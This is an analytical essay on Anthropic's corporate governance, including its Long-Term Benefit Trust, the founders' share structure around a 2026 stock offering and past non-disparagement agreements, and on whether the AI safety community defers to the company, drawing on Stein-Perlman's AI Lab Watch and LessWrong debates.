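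By late 2025 it was public that neither Amazon nor Google had voting shares, so the two investors Stein-Perlman had named could not have voted to remove the Trust's powers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares in October 2026. Any two of them therefore had more than a quarter of the founders' shares, enough to defeat the separate votes under the later rules. Lichtenberg's figures also imply that the seven together owned about a tenth of the company and a larger part of the voting stock, so they may have been close to the 15% needed to block the other route too. Before the stock offering, then, outside investors would have struggled to remove the Trust's powers without the founders' help.

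### The directors the Trust elected

The Trust did start electing directors. Soon after Stein-Perlman's post, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, to the board. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the Trust could fill four. As loops reported, the Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Kreps had resigned in May and the Trust had not replaced him, which left three directors elected by the Trust and three by stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive could break a tie.

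Even a full set of Trust-appointed directors might not have been able to make some decisions alone. In late 2025 Drake Thomas posted the March 2025 version of the certificate on LessWrong and pointed out a clause that was not in the 2023 version. For matters listed in a private agreement with investors, the board could need the consent of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of all directors. Three of five directors, or 60%, would fall short. Thomas thought the list might include firing the chief executive, and lowered his estimate of the Trust's hard power. Stein-Perlman, who had by then uploaded nearly every past version of the certificate, admitted he hadn't noticed the change. As far as he knew, the only lawyers who had read the document worked for Anthropic or advised it, and he wished an independent one would read it sceptically.

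The clause was gone from the certificate by September 2026, according to loops, though the agreement with investors probably still gave that director some powers.

### What the stock offering changed

After Anthropic decided to sell shares to the public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing special stock to protect Amodei and the other co-founders from outside shareholder pressure. A later report, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, said that Anthropic was asking stockholders to approve a version that would give the seven collective control of most corporate matters.

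Anthropic disclosed the details in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October. The founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, but together they can never outvote the founders. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them. The Trust keeps its Class T stock and generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board.

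Most of Stein-Perlman's questions from 2024 now had answers. The public knew which directors the Trust had elected, who its trustees were and who held the votes. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. Anthropic then filed its "trust and founder agreements" as exhibits, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic had kept the Trust's terms private for three years and published them when it went public, so the timing is weak evidence of whether it found them embarrassing.

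The offering also added a limit on the Trust, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. One of the Trust's four directors has "designated" status. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The trustees can therefore act freely on only three of the board's seven seats, one short of a majority.

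Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, which can contest the Trust's choices. Nasdaq normally requires the committee to be independent, but as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company", which is exempt. This exemption allows Amodei to serve.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Stein-Perlman had worried instead about investors who wanted profits, but the new structure gives ordinary investors very little say. The trustees now have more to fear from the company's leaders and employees. Employees may care about safety more than investors do, and many presumably joined for that reason, but they also tend to own stock. OpenAI's employees revolted when its board fired Altman,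 and Anthropic has given its own employees a formal role in a dispute of that kind.

Investors can still apply pressure without votes. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock around the offering and had agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment, bought about $1 billion of stock. A trustee considering a confrontation with management would have to consider how backers like these might react.

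The founders' control can end, because their Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, whereas the Trust's stock has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was one of the first trustees but left in April 2024. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Thomas had already said he worried more about the trustees' expertise and engagement in AI safety than about their legal powers.

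The fifth seat was empty. Anthropic (2026) had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was joining the Trust. He left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

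## Whether this scrutiny shows that the safety community is not deferential

When AI Lab Watch launched, a LessWrong commenter who had already talked to Stein-Perlman about the project welcomed it. The commenter wrote that critics often accuse people who worry about extreme risks from AI of preferring Anthropic for social reasons, and that the accusation had "some merit". Many of these people, the commenter said, know rather little about exactly how Anthropic differs from OpenAI. The commenter hoped that a site with all the facts in one place would fix this.

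A later, angrier critic replied to *Asks for Anthropic*, a list of requests that Stein-Perlman posted in 2024. This person described criticising the company many times, over its RSP and its lobbying among other things, and said they had been told each time that it would look better from behind the scenes, though nobody could reveal what was there. The critic allowed that the hidden facts might be reassuring, but found it "pretty sketchy" to ask outsiders to assume so.

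Both complaints are about deference, which means accepting a company's word or judgment instead of checking for oneself. Whether someone is deferring depends on how they reached their conclusion, not on whether it is right. For example, a person who believes Anthropic is the safest of the leading companies is deferring if they believe it because several friends work there and seem sensible, but not if they concluded it from reading Anthropic's test results.

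Private cooperation is harder to classify. People can advise a company in private without believing what it says, but private assurances often have to be taken on trust. In *questions for labs*, Stein-Perlman wrote that it was sometimes fine for companies to say somewhat different things about policy in public and in private. However, outsiders can't hold a company to statements they never heard.

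This had already happened with Anthropic. Many people believed that it had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. One commenter on *Asks for Anthropic* said the company had made no such commitment and that people had misread it. Another pointed out that Dustin Moskovitz, a major investor in Anthropic, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern both reported hearing privately from its chief executive that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. People still disagreed about whether that amounted to a promise. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to say publicly whether the RSP had replaced the old policy.

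### The non-disparagement agreements

Former employees may also keep quiet because they signed non-disparagement agreements. In mid-2024, after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign such agreements and forbidden them to mention it. He based this on private information that he could not share. He did not know of Anthropic withholding equity that people had already earned, but he thought the effect on public debate was similarly bad.

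Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded with the company's position in early July, in comments collected on LessWrong under *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He said Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point".

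Habryka thought this looked like a plain lie, because the agreements he knew about were clear. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, confirmed that his own agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence. But Nanda thought McCandlish might not have known, and that Anthropic had not acted that badly overall. McCandlish then wrote that the company was not claiming it had never offered a confidential agreement, only that everyone who had signed one could now say so. Habryka complained that this still didn't answer his question. Anthropic later released Nanda from his whole agreement, including the parts unrelated to safety.

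The original terms may simply have been boilerplate from Anthropic's lawyers. A commenter who ran a startup had received two template severance letters, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. A departing employee who refused to sign such a letter would usually lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, whereas OpenAI's staff stood to lose equity they had already earned. Even so, the silence of former Anthropic employees before July 2024 was weaker evidence that they were content than it seemed.

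People who stay silent because of a contract aren't deferring to anyone. The LessWrong thread doesn't look deferential either. Its participants went through a co-founder's statement clause by clause and got him to clarify it. Their scrutiny doesn't fully explain the change of policy, since by McCandlish's account Anthropic had started removing the terms a month earlier. One participant asked why the company hadn't said so when the OpenAI story broke.

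McCandlish had also invited readers to "keep up the pressure". Stein-Perlman replied "OK" and gave him a list of things to do, including publishing the Trust Agreement. Stein-Perlman said "yay" to some of the changes and added that if he ran Anthropic, he wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements.

### *Asks for Anthropic*

The longer list followed within weeks, apparently in late July or early August 2024. In it, Stein-Perlman complained that more than a year had passed since the July 2023 bug bounty pledge. He later marked that item "Done!", presumably after Anthropic announced its new programme on 8 August.

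The post is the hardest case to classify because it is both friendly and critical. In it, Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the best of the leading companies on safety. He had shown nearly all of it to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee, two weeks earlier. Within three days of posting it he regretted doing so, though he still thought the list itself was fine. He described it as part of his "help labs improve project" rather than his "hold labs accountable crusade".

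The 19 numbered requests are demanding, though. He wanted Anthropic to give METR and the British and American government institutes good access to its models before release, and to let them publish what they found. He also wanted it to disclose past security incidents, help employees flag false statements in public, and stop exaggerating its interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. He noted that the company had substantially raised its bar for dangerous autonomy without officially updating the RSP, though he admitted he hadn't tried hard to understand this.

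Stein-Perlman wrote that Dario Amodei was "clearly too bullish on self-governance" and that the co-founder Jack Clark was "clearly too anti-regulation". He gave no argument for either claim, but predicted that almost all of his friends would agree if they looked into it for an hour.

Hatfield-Dodds had passed the list to some colleagues. He declined to answer point by point, but said that many of the requests could not be implemented. He said that safety cases, and methods for controlling a model that might be scheming, were research areas less than a year old with no best practice to adopt, and that there were no established auditors or auditing standards. He asked how Anthropic should choose among auditors if dozens of organisations applied, whether they could keep a model without safety training from leaking, and who would decide what they could say about the results. He thought Anthropic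 had already considered doing more on most of the other requests and had settled on the best available trade-off.

Some of this is persuasive. Stein-Perlman had asked for testers to get a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and someone with a stolen password to that version could do real damage. But he had named the testers he had in mind, all of whom existed, and had asked only for basic access with no hands-on support from Anthropic's staff. Later events also make "unimplementable" look too strong. METR has now examined the company's in-house models, and Anthropic has published the Trust's terms. It also publishes regular risk reports, which comes close to another item on the list. None of this shows that Anthropic was acting on his requests.

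The argument about trade-offs is weaker as a reply to an outsider. Anthropic may well have weighed each measure carefully, but a reader who accepts this without seeing the reasoning is deferring in the way the critics object to.

Hatfield-Dodds also explained why so few of his colleagues join these discussions. He had to avoid revealing anything confidential, he routinely ran comments past several colleagues before posting, and people treated a misremembered detail as a lie. He blamed a "loud minority" for making the community around AI safety by far the most hostile and least charitable environment he spent time in. If he was right, deference can hardly describe the community as a whole, although a quiet majority could still defer.

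Adam Scholl, another participant, guessed instead that the stress came from having to defend a plan that made little sense. As he understood it, Anthropic was trying to build a mind far smarter than any human and would check that this was going well by "periodic vibe checks" on how worried its staff felt. Several people called this unfair, and one moderator objected that Scholl was psychologising. Scholl conceded that summarising the RSP in one sentence had probably been a mistake, but he stood by the sentence. He argued that nobody can yet test directly for the properties that matter, so testers look for distant proxies, such as whether a model can search a computer for passwords, and then people at Anthropic decide what the results mean. His account caricatures the RSP, which did set out tests and required safeguards, but it is fairly close to what Stein-Perlman found a year later, when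 he couldn't tell which results Anthropic had based its decision on.

Ben Pace sympathised with Hatfield-Dodds but blamed Anthropic's leaders. Employees had told Pace that they wanted to explain how the RSP might change but couldn't, which suggested to him that the secrecy went well beyond protecting trade secrets. He argued that a company with this much power over other people owes them direct answers. If it must be secretive by default, he said, it should employ people to find out what it can make public and to answer critics. Someone who evidently worked at Anthropic replied that everyone involved saw the damage to public communication as a drawback of the policy, but that no other policy was viable.

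Stein-Perlman ended up defending Anthropic in his own thread. He agreed that it had no "real plan" in the sense his critics meant, but he thought powerful AI built by Anthropic was likely to be better than what would happen otherwise. He also thought it was a mistake to judge a company in isolation, and that wanting Anthropic to slow down would be reasonable if the other companies didn't exist. One critic answered that this position would be easier to believe if Anthropic said publicly that nobody had a credible plan and asked for the whole industry to stop.

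He seems to have regretted posting the list more because of the argument it started than because of its contents. He wrote that he was "generally happy to loudly criticize Anthropic, obviously", but that this list was part of the 5% or so of his work that he did because someone at a company was receptive to feedback. He had written it for Hatfield-Dodds. He didn't want it to become bad publicity for Anthropic, and he said the replies were making him sad and distracted.

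Stein-Perlman's wish to spare Anthropic bad publicity was a kind of loyalty, but there is little sign that it led him to hold back. He left all the requests up, and his 2025 work on Anthropic's test results and security was harsher than the list. His favourable ranking wasn't deferential either, since he had spent months comparing the companies before he wrote it. His claim that the world is better off with Anthropic in the race is less well supported, because he referred to "various facts" about the company without saying what they were.

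### From one critic to a community

Someone could cite Stein-Perlman's work as evidence that the safety community is not deferential. They would argue that he belonged to the community, checked Anthropic's claims independently and criticised the company in public, and that the community welcomed his work. They would conclude that a deferential community would not have produced or rewarded such a person.

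Stein-Perlman belonged to the safety community. He published on its two main forums and was socially close to several of its research organisations. There is also little doubt that he checked on Anthropic. He obtained its certificate of incorporation, compared its test scores with METR's, and read its security standard closely enough to see what a late change had removed. He relied mostly on what the company chose to publish, but he treated the gaps as a problem rather than assuming the best.

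The safety community also welcomed Stein-Perlman's work, but this is weaker evidence against deference. His launch post scored 128 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and 225 on LessWrong, more than all but one of the fifty posts listed there for those five days. Lightcone later designed the new scorecard. But the project people applauded in April 2024 compared several companies, and one forum user observed that OpenAI and Anthropic came out as the least bad. Readers who already liked Anthropic could welcome that comparison without changing their opinion of the company.

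A better test is how people received his criticism of Anthropic, and the response was mixed but serious. His post on the Trust drew objections to the word "powerless" and offers to bet. The widely read blog Astral Codex Ten relayed his argument in a passage that an unofficial wiki about the blog reproduces. The passage also included a reply from people the blog called "Anthropic partisans", who said that many of Anthropic's shareholders have a special interest in AI safety, so a majority of them would be unlikely to overrule the Trust without a good reason. This is a reasonable point about how the shareholders might vote, but it also means that some of the people whose judgment of Anthropic the community might rely on own part of the company.

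Even if the community welcomed Stein-Perlman's scrutiny warmly, one diligent critic would refute only the claim that no one there checks what Anthropic says. Most members could still easily assume, without reading the documents, that everything in them is fine.

Some of the praise Stein-Perlman got suggests that such scrutiny was rare. Ben West wrote under the launch post that he had heard people discuss the idea for a while, but that nobody had been willing to go through the pain of making the site. Stein-Perlman predicted that almost all of his friends would agree with him about Anthropic's lobbying after an hour's research, which implies that many hadn't done that research. In 2025 he still knew of almost nobody else who was analysing the companies' dangerous-capability evaluations. People can fail to check because they are busy, and someone who has no opinion of Anthropic isn't deferring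 to it, but those who had formed a good opinion of it without checking were deferring.

His independence also makes him a poor guide to how other people behave. He had no funding for the site, so no funder could withdraw it. One LessWrong commenter thought that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety work, had become quite comfortable with criticism of OpenAI after Altman's firing, but that criticising Anthropic was still slightly risky. The commenter believed that the foundation would never ask anyone to hold back, but that people who didn't take the hint would get smaller grants. This is one person's impression, and fear of losing a grant isn't the same as trusting Anthropic. Still, if the impression is even partly right, a volunteer's frankness is weak evidence of how freely grantees can speak. The project also ended after less than a year and a half, so the community's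 approval never produced a permanent institution for this work.

### Other critics

The case against deference doesn't depend on Stein-Perlman alone. Habryka, Scholl and Pace also criticised Anthropic in public under their own names, and Greenblatt objected to the change in its security standard three months before Stein-Perlman wrote about it. One commenter on *Asks for Anthropic* agreed that Anthropic was the best of the leading companies, but put the chance that it would directly cause an existential catastrophe at perhaps 2–5% and called that "wildly high". The same commenter thought Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 was misleading, because the company argued against enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred and didn't acknowledge that an AI takeover could not be undone.

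Stein-Perlman's September 2025 post on policy advocacy is also scrutiny, but his remark that many people overestimated Anthropic's support for SB 1047 is evidence that others were deferential. They could have checked, because the company's letter was public. They erred in Anthropic's favour, as one would expect if they were relying on its reputation, though some may have relied only on headlines.

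Remmelt Ellen and Mikhail Samin went further than Stein-Perlman. Ellen argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that Anthropic's early researchers had in effect been moderate accelerationists, who sped up AI development and gave flawed safety reasons for doing so. He also wrote that the community had stopped asking whether Anthropic was living up to the justification for founding it, so his post is both an example of scrutiny and a complaint about deference. Samin collected cases in which he thought the company's leaders had been misleading. One reader agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and that someone should list them in one place, but thought Samin was trying more to lower trust in the company than to find out the truth, and had ignored the possibility that its leaders had sometimes changed their minds. It is fair to hold a critic to that standard, and doing so would be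 deferential only if the reader held Anthropic to a lower one.

Some of the community's donors have also faced criticism for investing in Anthropic. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who both fund AI safety work, were among its first big investors. When a critic suggested on LessWrong that the company would have struggled to start without them, Tallinn replied that it could certainly have raised the money elsewhere, perhaps on better terms. But he thought it plausible that having investors who cared about safety had helped it recruit, and he admitted that it was hard to know whether such investments did more good than harm.

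In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier AI companies altogether. His appeal was a judgment about where such people should work, and it didn't depend on checking any particular Anthropic claim. It shows that a prominent figure was willing to reject Anthropic's argument to recruits that safety-minded people do the most good from inside. But it came a year after AI Lab Watch had stopped, and he would have had little reason to make it unless many people still accepted that argument. Some of them had presumably examined the company closely before they joined.
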